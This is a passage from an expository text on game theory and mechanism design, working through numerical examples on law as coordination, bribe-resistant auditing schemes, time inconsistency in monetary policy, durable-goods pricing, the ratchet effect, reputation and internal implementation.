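If each constable expects the other to go, both go. Dumping would then leave the owner with 3 − 4 = −1, so he does not dump. If each expects the other to stay away, neither goes, and the owner dumps and keeps the 3. The law and the payoffs are the same in both equilibria. No superior has to discipline the constables, because each one's best response depends only on what he expects his colleague to do.

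In a third equilibrium, the two constables visit the factory and take 4 whether or not the owner has dumped. He then dumps, since he would lose the 4 anyway. The law can establish when each constable should expect the other to visit, so that they take the 4 as a fine for dumping rather than as a robbery.

A written law cannot sustain conduct that is not an equilibrium. If the fine were 1, each constable would collect 0.5 for an effort that costs him 1, so neither would go, whatever he expected the other to do. Basu argues that many laws are ignored because they direct people towards conduct that at least one of them, often an official, would rather avoid.

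Experiments support part of the theory. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game of Hawk and Dove, in which each player wants to insist while the other yields, but both do badly if neither yields. Players tended to reach the equilibrium that a third party's message highlighted, even when the message was openly chosen at random. A message can therefore coordinate people whose interests conflict, even if nobody enforces it. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself to bring about the desired equilibrium.

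Rasmusen thinks law is used mainly to coerce, and that coordination is one of its several other uses. Mailath and colleagues can agree that people obey out of fear, because in their model many people carry out the coercion, and they do so expecting one another to take part.

### Courts with authority to lose

If law is cheap talk, a rule-maker has power only because others respond to what she says. Mailath and colleagues define a person as having authority over a set of outcomes if she can bring about any of them by sending the right message, given how others respond to messages. Among friends who care most about eating together, anyone could have authority over the choice of restaurant. A frail Mafia boss has authority over a killer who fears what the other members would do to him if he refused an order.

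A court can lose this authority by using it badly. In one of their examples, a fraction x of drivers obey a speed limit. With one choice of numbers, a driver who obeys gets 6x from safer roads, and a driver who speeds gets 6x + 1 − 2x, where the 2x is subtracted because the police catch him more easily when few others speed. Obeying is better when more than half of drivers obey.

Now suppose some drivers are reckless and always speed. They make up one third of drivers in a good state, which has probability 1/4, and two thirds in a bad one. The other drivers are prudent and have the payoffs above. They do not know the state, and without guidance they all speed and get 1 each. The court knows the state. If it announces a limit only in the good state, prudent drivers obey and get 4 each.

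A court that wants prudent drivers to do well is tempted to announce the limit in the bad state too, because prudent drivers who trusted it and obeyed would get 2 instead of 1. But they would then see that most drivers had ignored the limit, and in the equilibrium that Mailath and colleagues describe, they would never obey the court again. The court would gain 1 today and lose an average of 3/4 in every later period, so it does better not to announce the limit in the bad state if it values each period at least 4/7 as much as the one before. (Mailath and colleagues put the threshold at 2/3 because they count the payoff when everyone speeds as 0, although their formula gives 1.) Mailath and colleagues suggest that real courts make the same calculation when they avoid rulings that the public might ignore.

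### Rules that the players can replace or refuse

Officials can undo a rule, but so can the players, if they agree among themselves to replace it. Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983) shows that players may unanimously reject even an *incentive-efficient* rule, meaning one where no other incentive-compatible rule would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

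For example, two partners have to choose project A, B or C. Each partner is equally likely to be type a or type b, and knows only his own type.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, type a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| First partner, type b | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Second partner, type a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second partner, type b | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Their rule asks both partners for their types and picks the project with the highest total payoff. That project is A if both are type a, C if the first is b and the second a, and B whenever the second is b. Both partners do best by being honest, so the rule is efficient. For instance, a second partner of type a expects 1.5 if he is honest and 1 if he claims to be b.

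After the partners have learned their types, somebody proposes to drop the rule and choose A. A first partner of type a expects 2 from the rule and 3 from A, and a second partner of type a expects 1.5 and 3. If both are type a, both vote for the change, which does no harm because the rule would also have picked A. But if the proposal fails, the vote undermines the honest reporting on which the rule relies. A second partner of type a who voted for it now knows that the first is type b. An honest report would lead to C, which is worth nothing to him, so he claims to be b and gets 1 from project B. The first partner then gets 3 instead of 5.

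Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can resist such rejection, and they prove that some rules are both durable and efficient. A designer who cannot forbid renegotiation should look for one of these rules, which must meet a stricter requirement than incentive compatibility.

The timing of the vote also matters. Before learning their types, the partners expect 3 and 2.25 from the rule and only 1.5 each from always choosing A, so both would vote to keep it. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how private information interacts with when people commit to a mechanism.

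Players may also refuse to use a mechanism. *Mechanism Design in the Presence of a Pre-Existing Game* (Roth and Shorrer, 2015) studies a designer who cannot force anyone to take part. Players choose whether to sign away their decision rights, and those who decline go on acting as they please. Roth and Shorrer ask which goals the designer can achieve in every equilibrium.

If the players have no private information, the answer differs little from the standard theory's. For example, two hunters who expect each other to hunt hares could sign a contract that commits both to the stag and is void unless both sign. A small bonus for signing gives each a reason to sign even if he expects the other to refuse, so they no longer get stuck hunting hares. But with private information, Roth and Shorrer find cases in which the designer cannot achieve many goals that a standard designer could. Some simple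 mechanisms designed to produce good equilibria also produce very bad ones, and Roth and Shorrer take this as a warning to people who design real markets.

### Groups that punish their own members

The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that agreements need an external power to enforce them. Shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems are a hard test of that claim, because each user gains by taking too much. Suppose eight herders share a pasture, and one who overgrazes gains 4 while each of the others loses 1. A fine of 6 would stop him. But if a herder loses 2 by imposing the fine and saves only 1, he would rather let somebody else impose it. The herders would therefore need a reason to punish overgrazing as well as a rule against it.

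Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether groups could manage such a resource without an outside enforcer. In some experiments, the participants could only talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could not talk but could punish one another repeatedly. In a third set, they talked once and could then punish one another repeatedly. The first two sets separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of punishment, and the third tests an agreement that the group can enforce itself.

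Ostrom and colleagues concluded that self-governance is possible. According to *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014), a major thesis of their work is that non-binding talk alone is a powerful tool for managing a shared resource and may make an outside regulator unnecessary. This fits the view of rules as shared expectations. However, the experimenters supplied the opportunities to punish, whereas real herders would have to create and maintain their own.

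Field research suggests that many groups do reach the good equilibrium. Ostrom (1999) reports that local users in all parts of the world have created a wide variety of institutions to manage shared resources, some alone and others with help from external authorities. She also notes cases in which overuse has continued unabated, so groups can also get stuck in the bad equilibrium.

### Making bribes fail

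Hurwicz's guards can fail because one bribes another. A designer may be able to prevent this by making it hard for the guards to agree on a bribe, without having to find honest ones. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) proposes a method that resembles poker.

In their example, a developer named Dave will earn £10 million if he can build a hotel. Ray, the regulator, hires an auditor named Anne to check whether the hotel would harm wildlife. Anne may find evidence of harm, which she can destroy but not invent, and Dave may pay her to destroy it. Ray could prevent this by promising her £10.1 million for any evidence, more than Dave would be willing to pay, but that is expensive.

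Under the alternative, Ray secretly gives Anne and Dave each a random number between 0 and 1. If Anne shows her evidence, Ray refuses permission and reveals both numbers. He pays £10.1 million to whoever has the higher number, but only if it is at least twice the other. Each of them wins with probability 1/4, so Ray expects to pay £5.05 million, half as much as before.

Suppose Anne and Dave consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A player whose number is 1 would win half the time if the evidence came out, which is worth £5.05 million to him, so he refuses the £5 million. Anyone with a number above about 0.99 also refuses. The players then know that anyone still willing to deal has a lower number. Among those who remain, a player with the highest number would again win half the time, so he refuses as well. The reasoning repeats until nobody accepts. Economists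 call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where a seller's willingness to sell suggests that the car is bad.

This version can still fail if a criminal organisation acts as a go-between. It could ask both players for their numbers, let them show the evidence whenever one would win, and arrange a bribe whenever neither would. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore make the winning margin random too. Ray multiplies the higher number by a third random number, which nobody sees in advance, and the player who holds the higher number wins only if the result still exceeds the other player's number. The change leaves the average cost the same. They prove that this mechanism defeats every side agreement, even one that a go-between can enforce, and that no cheaper mechanism can do so. Adding monitors reduces the cost in inverse proportion to their number.

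The proof assumes that Ray cannot fine either player and that neither minds risk. Ray must also make the players look at their numbers and accept their prizes, because they could otherwise restore the bribe by promising not to. In the basic version, Dave sometimes receives £10.1 million for proposing a harmful hotel. Stapenhurst and Clausen show how to reward him less often by rigging the numbers in Anne's favour.

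The mechanism weakens the case for an endless regress, since two dishonest people can guard each other, but only if a third keeps them uncertain. Stapenhurst and Clausen assume, as most work on mechanism design does, that the government commits to drawing the numbers as announced and paying accordingly. They point out that casinos stay credible by using certified algorithms and submitting to regular inspections by gaming commissions. Ray would need inspectors too, and an inspector who could see the numbers could sell that information to Dave.

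## Fixed rules against rules revised during play

The regulator in Stapenhurst and Clausen's scheme must pay his prizes exactly as announced, even when he would rather not. A rule-maker who is free to revise her rule can also leave it alone, so it is not obvious why she would want to be bound like this. According to Fischer (1988), this was the weak point in the general case for monetary rules until 1977, because a central bank with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy.

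Kydland and Prescott answered that people respond to what the policymaker will want to do later as well as to what she does. If they expect her to revise her plan, they change their own decisions in advance, and she can't undo this by behaving well. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best once others have acted on it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, and not just under a greedy despot whose subjects have obvious reasons to complain.

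### Inflation that everyone expects

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls below its usual level. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

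Kydland and Prescott argue from a graph, but a formula with simple numbers shows the same thing. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected, both in per cent. Suppose each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the central bank would like unemployment to be 2 points below its usual level. It also dislikes inflation. Its loss is

π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)².

If the bank promises zero inflation, the public believes the promise and the bank keeps it, the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. But once wages are set on that basis, the bank can cut the loss to 1 + 1 = 2 by creating inflation of 1. In general, its best choice of inflation is halfway between zero and πᵉ + 2.

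| Expected inflation | Bank's best choice | Loss from that choice | Loss from zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 6.125 | 12.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

People who understand the bank's aims will expect 2% inflation, because that is the only expectation the bank would choose to fulfil. If they expected zero, for example, it would choose 1%. When people expect 2% and the bank chooses 2%, unemployment is at its usual level, as it would have been if the bank had kept its promise. The country therefore gains nothing from the inflation, and the loss is 8 instead of 4.

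If people expect inflation of 2 and the bank delivers zero anyway, it causes a recession, with a loss of 16 (last column). Intending zero inflation is therefore not enough. The bank needs people to believe in zero inflation before they set wages, and it can't give them a reason to unless something binds it to that policy.

### Where the loss comes from

The same structure appears in any plan with two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies, and let x₁ and x₂ be what people decide in each period. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂). Their later decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂), and society's objective S depends on all four. A government that chooses g₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and sets

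∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

The best plan from the start also has to count the effect of g₂ on decisions that people made while expecting it. This adds

∂X₁/∂g₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

to the left-hand side. The two plans agree only if the extra term is zero, either because people's early decisions don't depend on the later policy or because small changes in those decisions don't matter to society. When a planner controls a rocket, the first of these holds, since a rocket does not adjust its course today to what the planner will do tomorrow.

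Kydland and Prescott's simplest case is a flood plain. Society would prefer to have no houses there, but once people build them, they are worth protecting with dams and levees. If the government could commit to providing no protection, nobody would build. Without that commitment, or a law against building, people build houses and the government protects them. With patents, by contrast, governments do keep their promise of exclusive rights. Once an inventor has made a discovery, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but hardly anyone proposes deciding each patent on that basis, because there would soon be fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that oil companies were similarly holding back investment because they expected price controls. A working-class majority might even choose a constitution that stops it from seizing capitalists' wealth, since people save more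 when they think their savings are safe, and more capital raises wages.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated what happens when a government keeps revising a policy using the best available methods. In their model, the government varies an investment tax credit to keep an industry stable. Statisticians estimate how firms invest, and the government computes the best policy assuming that firms will keep investing this way. Firms then adapt to the new policy, so the statisticians revise their estimates and the government revises the credit again.

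In one run, the first two revisions made the industry steadier. After the third, performance got worse, and the process settled on a policy clearly inferior to never varying the credit. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing the targets for output, investment and the other quantities by 10% on average. In another run the process never settled, and each revision produced larger swings than the last. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple fixed formula that did better. These were numerical examples with partly assumed parameters, so they show that repeated revision can destabilise an economy, but not how often it does.

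Kydland and Prescott object to discretion because no one can make future policymakers take account of what people are deciding today, not because they think policymakers are "stupid or evil".

### A seller who can lower her price

A seller with one object and one buyer faces the same problem. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a seller who can commit does best with a price of 1/2, which earns 0.25 on average. Now suppose she can make a second offer if the buyer refuses the first, and both of them value a gain in the second period half as much as the same gain in the first.

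Suppose buyers with values above some cutoff v accept the first price. If the buyer refuses, the seller infers that his value is between 0 and v, and her best second price is v/2. A buyer with value v must be indifferent between accepting p now and paying v/2 later:

v − p = ½(v − v/2), so p = ¾v.

Her expected revenue is then

(1 − v) · ¾v + ½ · (v/2)².

The first part is the chance of an immediate sale times the price, and the second is the discounted revenue from the later offer. The sum is highest at v = 0.6, so she asks for 0.45 and then for 0.30. Her expected revenue is 0.18 from the first offer and 0.045 from the second, a total of 0.225, which is 10% less than under commitment.

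The buyer foresees the second offer, which would otherwise be pure gain for the seller, so she has to cut her first price. Even so, a buyer who values the object at 0.55, and would have paid a fixed price of 1/2 at once, now waits. Her inability to commit raises the buyer's expected surplus from 0.125 to about 0.163, and their combined surplus rises slightly because more sales take place. Unlike in the inflation example, where discretion helps nobody, here it harms only the rule-maker, so a government that cared about both parties would have no reason to help her commit.

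In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist who can keep cutting her price forever has no monopoly power if she can change it quickly enough. *The effect of a finite time horizon in the durable good monopoly* (2014) explains the reasoning. Customers who see a high price expect the seller to lower it later to sell to people who value the good less, so they wait. She foresees this and drops her price to the competitive level at once. Economists later proved versions of the conjecture.

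In the uniform example, let δ be the discount factor, meaning the present value of 1 received at the next price change. In the equilibrium where each price is a fixed fraction of the highest value the buyer might still have, the first price is s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − δ), and the seller's revenue is half of that. Quicker price changes bring δ closer to 1, so both the first price and the revenue fall toward zero.

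| Discount factor between price changes | First price | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

A deadline changes this. With only two offers and a discount factor of 0.99, the seller earns about 0.248, nearly as much as under full commitment. She makes almost all her sales with the second offer, which she cannot revise. Her profit suffers when she can revise her offer many more times, so an auctioneer who has to leave town tonight is in a stronger position than one who can stay and keep making offers.

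### The ratchet effect

When the parties deal with each other repeatedly, an honest answer can worsen the terms a player gets later. A factory that beats its target gets a higher target the next year, so its manager learns not to beat targets. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed it in papers from 1987 and 1988 that began the modern theory of short-term contracts.

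Suppose a ministry buys from a firm in each of two years and can commit to terms for only one year at a time. The firm's cost is 1 per unit if it is efficient and 2 if it is not. In the second year the ministry wants 10 units and pays no more than it must. If it knows the firm is efficient, it pays 10 and the firm makes no profit. If it believes the firm is inefficient, it pays 20, and an efficient firm would make a profit of 10.

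In the first year the ministry offers two contracts, hoping that each type of firm will pick a different one. The contract for an efficient firm is 10 units for a payment of T, and the one for an inefficient firm is q units for 2q, which just covers its costs. An efficient firm that picks its own contract makes a profit of T − 10 this year and nothing next year. If it pretends to be inefficient, it makes q this year and 10 next year. So T must be at least 20 + q for the efficient firm to pick its own contract.

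That is so generous that the inefficient firm wants it too. It can supply 10 units at a cost of 20, take a profit of q, and refuse to deal with the ministry the next year. Raising the payment in the other contract doesn't help, because the efficient firm then needs a higher T as well. The two types will choose different contracts only if q = 0, so the ministry can learn the firm's cost in the first year only by buying nothing from an inefficient firm.

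If the ministry could commit for two years, it would offer the same pair of contracts each year, with T = 10 + q. An efficient firm would have no reason to hide its cost, since revealing it would not change next year's terms. An inefficient firm would lose money by imitating an efficient one whenever q is below 10.

### Choosing what to learn

The standard revelation principle does not hold when the designer can revise the rules during play, because it assumes the designer can promise not to exploit an honest report. For three decades, economists studying this problem had to restrict either the contracts or the number of periods.

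In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta give a general form of mechanism for a designer who can bind herself only one period at a time. The player reports his type to the mechanism, but the designer doesn't see the report. The mechanism announces a belief, meaning a probability for each possible type, and chooses the period's outcome from that belief alone. Doval and Skreta prove that whatever a designer could achieve in equilibrium with any sequence of short-term mechanisms, she can also achieve with mechanisms of this form. The player takes part and reports honestly, and the announced belief is always the correct one to hold after hearing it.

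The seller's first offer of 0.45 fits this description. The buyer enters his value. If it is 0.6 or more, the mechanism sells him the object and announces that his value lies between 0.6 and 1. If not, it announces that his value lies between 0 and 0.6, and the seller updates her beliefs accordingly.

Under full commitment, the designer has to make sure that players want to take part and want to be honest. Doval and Skreta add *sequential rationality*, which requires the designer's next action to be the best one for her given the belief the mechanism has announced. The average of the announced beliefs, weighted by how often the mechanism announces each one, must also equal her initial belief. With these conditions, she can treat the whole problem as an optimisation problem without having to track the player's complicated bluffing.

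Announcing beliefs also avoids an infinite regress. If a mechanism instead announced a recommendation for every future period, and there were no last period, those recommendations would have to describe future mechanisms, which make recommendations of their own, and so on.

A designer who cannot commit to long-term rules therefore has to decide how much to learn about the player's type. If she tailors the current outcome closely to that type, the outcome reveals it, and she will exploit the information later. Doval and Skreta compare her to someone managing two people, the informed player and her own future self.

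This changes what we know about selling. In earlier work, Skreta had found that posted prices are the best a seller can do over two periods when she observes the buyer's message. With the message hidden, she can sometimes do better by *rationing*, that is, by leaving to chance whether a willing buyer gets the object. Take a discount factor of 0.9. The best pair of posted prices is about 0.465 and then 0.423, which earns 0.2327. Suppose the seller instead offers the buyer two options in the first period:

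- buy for certain at about 0.461, or
- enter a draw with a 36% chance of buying at 0.40.

A buyer with a value above 0.9 buys for certain, and one with a value between 0.4 and 0.9 enters the draw. If no sale takes place, the seller can't tell whether the buyer lost the draw or never entered it. He may well have a high value, so she is willing to ask for 0.45 in the second period. Her revenue is about 0.2347.

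The design only just satisfies sequential rationality, because in the second period a price of 0.36 would earn the seller exactly as much as 0.45. If the draw gave buyers a better chance of winning, fewer of those with high values would be left, and she would prefer the lower price. The design also requires that she not see whether the buyer entered the draw. If she could see that he had not, she would conclude that his value was below 0.4 and ask for 0.20. A buyer with a value of 0.8 would then stay out of the draw and wait for the low price.

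The gain is less than 1%, and Doval and Skreta find that with these values, rationing beats posted prices only when the discount factor is close to 1. The result may also depend partly on the two-period limit. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) prove that posted prices are optimal when the seller can keep making offers indefinitely and the buyer has one of two possible values. Together, the two results suggest that designing a better mechanism recovers little of what the seller loses by being unable to commit.

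The problem is less severe if the player's type changes over time, because his earlier report then reveals less about his current type. Doval and Skreta apply their method to a seller who offers a good of adjustable quality and later an add-on that the same buyer may want. In the first sale, the seller sometimes supplies lower quality than she would if she could commit, and sometimes higher. She also gives some groups of buyers the same quality to avoid learning which group a buyer belongs to.

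### What revision is good for

The usual argument for discretion is that events will occur that the rule's author did not foresee. To add such an event to the inflation example, suppose that after people have set wages, a shock z raises unemployment by z points, where z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The central bank sees the shock before it acts. Its loss is now π² + (2 + z − (π − πᵉ))².

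A bank bound to zero inflation does not respond to the shock. A bank with discretion chooses inflation of 2 + z/2, which offsets part of the shock but averages 2. A rule fixed in advance could instead set inflation at z/2.

| Policy | Average loss if z is ±2 | Average loss if z is ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation, whatever happens | 8 | 20 |
| Discretion | 10 | 16 |
| Inflation of z/2, fixed in advance | 6 | 12 |

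The bank does better under the rigid rule when shocks are small and with discretion when they are large, but the conditional rule beats both in either case. Kydland and Prescott likewise say in a footnote that uncertainty doesn't change their argument, because a plan can specify a response to each thing the policymaker might observe.

So the case for revision is strongest where nobody can write the conditions down, as when framers draft a constitution. A court may also be unable to verify the shock, in which case a bank could report a bad shock whenever it wanted some inflation. And as the fuel authority's example showed, a planner who is free to respond to what she hears can sometimes achieve goals that a planner bound by a published mechanism cannot.

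The rule itself may also rest on a mistake. Kydland and Prescott, who thought economists did not yet understand business cycles, saw this risk as a reason to keep policy fixed, whereas supporters of discretion usually see it as a reason to allow revision. They said that until there was a tested theory, active stabilisation might be dangerous, and constant tax rates and steady growth in the money supply were safer. In their simulations, a government that kept correcting its estimates did worse than one that left its policy alone.

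Kydland and Prescott allowed for rules to change, but argued that changing them should be slow and difficult except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. They also argued that rules should be simple, so that everybody notices when a policymaker departs from one.

The delay removes the temptation but still allows the rule to change. If wage agreements last one year, every agreement signed before the announcement has expired by the time the new rule applies. The policymaker can no longer surprise anyone, so she has to treat πᵉ as equal to π. Her loss is then π² + 4, and she chooses zero inflation of her own accord. She can still correct a mistaken rule, but she can't respond to a shock that ends within the year. In the inflation example, then, the harm comes from revising the rule after people have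 committed themselves. This applies less fully to the seller, whose customers can wait for an announced price cut as easily as for a surprise one.

### Rules that nobody sees a reason to change

Even a rule-maker who is free to correct her mistakes may not notice them, because the rule determines what she sees. A shop that charges 1/2 learns how many customers will pay that price, but not how many more would have paid 1/3.

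Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study a designer who doesn't know the distribution of players' types and learns about it only from their behavior under her own mechanism. They call a mechanism *stable* if it is optimal under at least one belief that fits the data it produces. They study only where learning could end, not how it proceeds, so they assume she has run the mechanism long enough to know how often players send each message.

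This test is easy to pass. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a seller charges 0.2. She observes that 80% of customers buy. Those 80% could all value the good at exactly 0.2 and the rest at nothing, and if so, 0.2 is the best possible price. The same reasoning works for any other price, so with these values every posted price can be stable.

Feng and Liu therefore add a stricter test, in which the designer learns the true distribution over some small set of types. A mechanism is *robustly stable* if, whenever that set is small enough, nothing she learns would lead her to change the mechanism. The price of 0.2 fails this test. If the seller discovers that only 5% of customers have values between 0.2 and 0.25, she knows that 75% would pay 0.25, so charging that price would raise her revenue per customer from 0.16 to 0.1875.

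For a single seller and buyer, Feng and Liu prove that a posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local peak of revenue, meaning that no nearby price earns more. The proof assumes that the distribution has no gaps or lumps and that revenue doesn't rise and fall infinitely often. If revenue has only one peak, the seller ends up with the price she would have chosen if she had known the distribution from the start.

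If revenue has two peaks as the price varies, the seller may get stuck at the lower one. Suppose 70% of customers have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 30% between 0.4 and 1. At a price of 1/2, a quarter of them buy, and revenue is 1/8 per customer. Slightly higher and slightly lower prices both earn less. But at 2/7, half would buy, and revenue would be 1/7, which is 14% higher. To get there, she would have to cut her price by more than 40%. Her revenue would fall at first, and she would have no reason in her data to expect a gain.

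Feng and Liu use the same idea to criticise rules that designers choose for the worst case. Such a rule may produce data showing that the worst case isn't true, which gives the designer a reason to replace it. A rule that no one has committed to keeping can therefore last for less or more time than its quality deserves. The result also limits the argument for revision, because the freedom to revise corrects a rule only if the rule-maker is willing to try something quite different or learns about the players from another source.

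### Reputation in place of commitment

A rule-maker who cannot bind herself may still keep to a rule because she will need people's trust again. Suppose the mayor faces a different factory owner each year, and each owner knows all the past taxes. In a single year, she gets 2 if she and the owner choose at the same time and 3 if she can commit to the low tax.

Patience alone does not determine which of these happens. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) sets out that a patient long-run player who faces a series of short-run opponents can have many equilibrium payoffs if everyone knows her preferences. Owners might trust the mayor until she first sets a high tax, or they might never trust her.

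*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) showed that a small doubt about the long-run player's type removes the bad equilibria. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that she is a type who always plays the move she would most like to commit to. Then her payoff in every equilibrium is above a bound, which approaches her payoff under commitment as she becomes more patient.

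The mayor's case shows why. Suppose owners initially think there is a 1% chance that she is an honest type who always sets the low tax. An ordinary mayor can imitate that type. An owner refuses to build only if he thinks the probability of the low tax is at most 1/2. If she then sets the low tax, Bayes' rule implies that the probability that she is honest at least doubles, because an honest mayor was certain to set it. Six doublings are enough to raise that probability from 1% to 64%, at which point the next owner will build. So at most six owners can refuse if she keeps setting the low tax.

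In each of those years she gets 1, and in every other year she gets 3. If she values each year at 99% of the one before, her average payoff is at least 2.88, and at 95% it is at least 2.47. With an initial probability of one in a million, at most 19 owners can refuse, and at 99% she still averages at least 2.65. The guarantee is much lower for an impatient mayor. At 90% and an initial probability of 1%, it is only 2.06, hardly more than she gets without any reputation.

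The argument requires owners to see the behaviour that matters to them. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when the players don't move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same. This affects the mayor who sets the tax after the owner has decided whether to build. The owner wants to know how she would tax a large plant. If nobody trusts her enough to build one, she may never get the chance to show that she would not raise the tax on it, even if she taxes old plants lightly for decades.

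A central bank that follows the conditional rule of the last example needs a reputation for responding to shocks in a certain way, but the public may see only the inflation and not the shocks. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) refines the earlier conditions for long-run players who act on signals of this kind. When a higher signal makes a higher action more worthwhile, such a player can secure the commitment payoff if and only if her ideal rule is monotone, meaning that a higher signal never leads to a lower action. The bank's rule is monotone because it calls for more inflation when unemployment rises more.

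*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that reputation can be worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, if the players' actions affect the chance that the relationship ends for good. In the mayor's case, enduring six bad years benefits her only if there is a seventh. If each owner who distrusts her might close the town's last factory, the game may end before then. The paper also identifies conditions under which she still secures the commitment payoff.

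Reputation also does not help everyone who lacks commitment. The seller with one object faces a buyer who thinks ahead as carefully as she does, and she has no later customers whose trust she could earn by refusing to cut her price.

### Peasants and dictators in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested whether people behave as these models predict. One of their games is a simple version of the *capital levy*, a tax on wealth that people have already accumulated. A peasant decides how much to invest and a dictator decides how much of the result to take. Suppose the peasant has 10 bags of grain, and each bag he plants yields two. If the dictator sets the tax after the harvest, he does best by taking all of it, so the peasant plants nothing. The peasant keeps his 10 bags and the dictator gets none. If the dictator can commit before planting to a tax of slightly less than half, the peasant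 plants all 10 bags and harvests 20. He keeps a little more than 10 and the dictator gets a little less than 10.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995), in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, compared the two arrangements in the laboratory and found that commitment significantly increased efficiency, as the theory predicts. Walters (1991), in *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games*, had set out a design with a third arrangement, in which a dictator without commitment can build a reputation. Walters describes reputation as sharing features with both other arrangements, since the dictator remains free to take the whole harvest but may have reason not to.

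*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested experimentally whether people agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them, as long as there are no bargaining costs. It found that commitment problems hinder such agreement. In *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game* (Camera, Charness and colleagues, 2025), groups contributed to a common fund, and one member could then either invest the money for everyone or keep it. Groups did worse with such an administrator than in the standard game, where contributions go to the public good automatically. The administrators' choices also depended on whether the experimenters described the task as providing a public good or as expropriating resources, which a model containing only payoffs would not have predicted, since the payoffs were the same.

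## What a self-interested rule-maker gains by also playing

A mayor whom nobody trusts to keep taxes low can get a larger plant built without years of good behaviour by signing a contract that pays the factory owner 2 if she sets the high tax. Suppose both then choose at the same time. Under the contract, the high tax gives her 0 if he keeps his old plant and 2 if he builds, while the low tax gives her 1 if he keeps it and 3 if he builds. She prefers the low tax either way, so he builds, and she gets 3 without paying him anything.

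The mayor has changed the rules of a game in which she also has a move and a payoff. A player in her position can gain by making promises like this one. She can also gain from knowing something the other players don't, provided she doesn't reveal it when she proposes the rules.

### Promises from inside the game

In *Internal Implementation*, Ashton Anderson, Yoav Shoham and Alon Altman (2010) analysed games in which one of the players, the implementor, can make binding promises of payments that depend on the outcome, as Monderer and Tennenholtz's outside party can. Unlike that party, she has her own stake in the outcome and pays out of her own winnings.

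As with the outside party, securing an outcome z costs her gᵢ(z) for each other player i, the amount that player would gain by being the only one to depart from z. She therefore picks the outcome that maximises

u₁(z) − Σ gᵢ(z), summed over all players except herself.

The formula omits the rule-maker's own temptation to depart from z because she can remove it at no cost by promising the others a large sum if she departs, as the mayor did. An outside party who wanted the same outcome would have to pay enough to offset her temptation as well.

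The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how the rule-maker uses this power. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| She defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without promises, both defect and get 3 each. The next table gives the implementor's result for each outcome she could aim for.

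| Outcome | Her payoff before payments | What she must pay him | What she keeps | What he ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| She defects, he cooperates | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| She cooperates, he defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Both defect | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She does best by promising to pay him 3, plus a token amount to break the tie, whenever he cooperates. Cooperating is then better for him whatever she does. She defects and pays him, which leaves her with 6 and him with 3. Without the promise, each would have had 3.

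Mutual cooperation would produce 14 in total, but she settles for an outcome that produces 9. If she cooperated, he could get 9 by defecting, so she would have to leave him that much and would keep 5. By defecting herself, she cuts what he can get on his own to 3 and keeps 6. With two players, the implementor always keeps the total payoff minus the most that the other player could get against her move, so she wants the total to be large and his alternatives to be poor.

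### Who benefits from the power to promise

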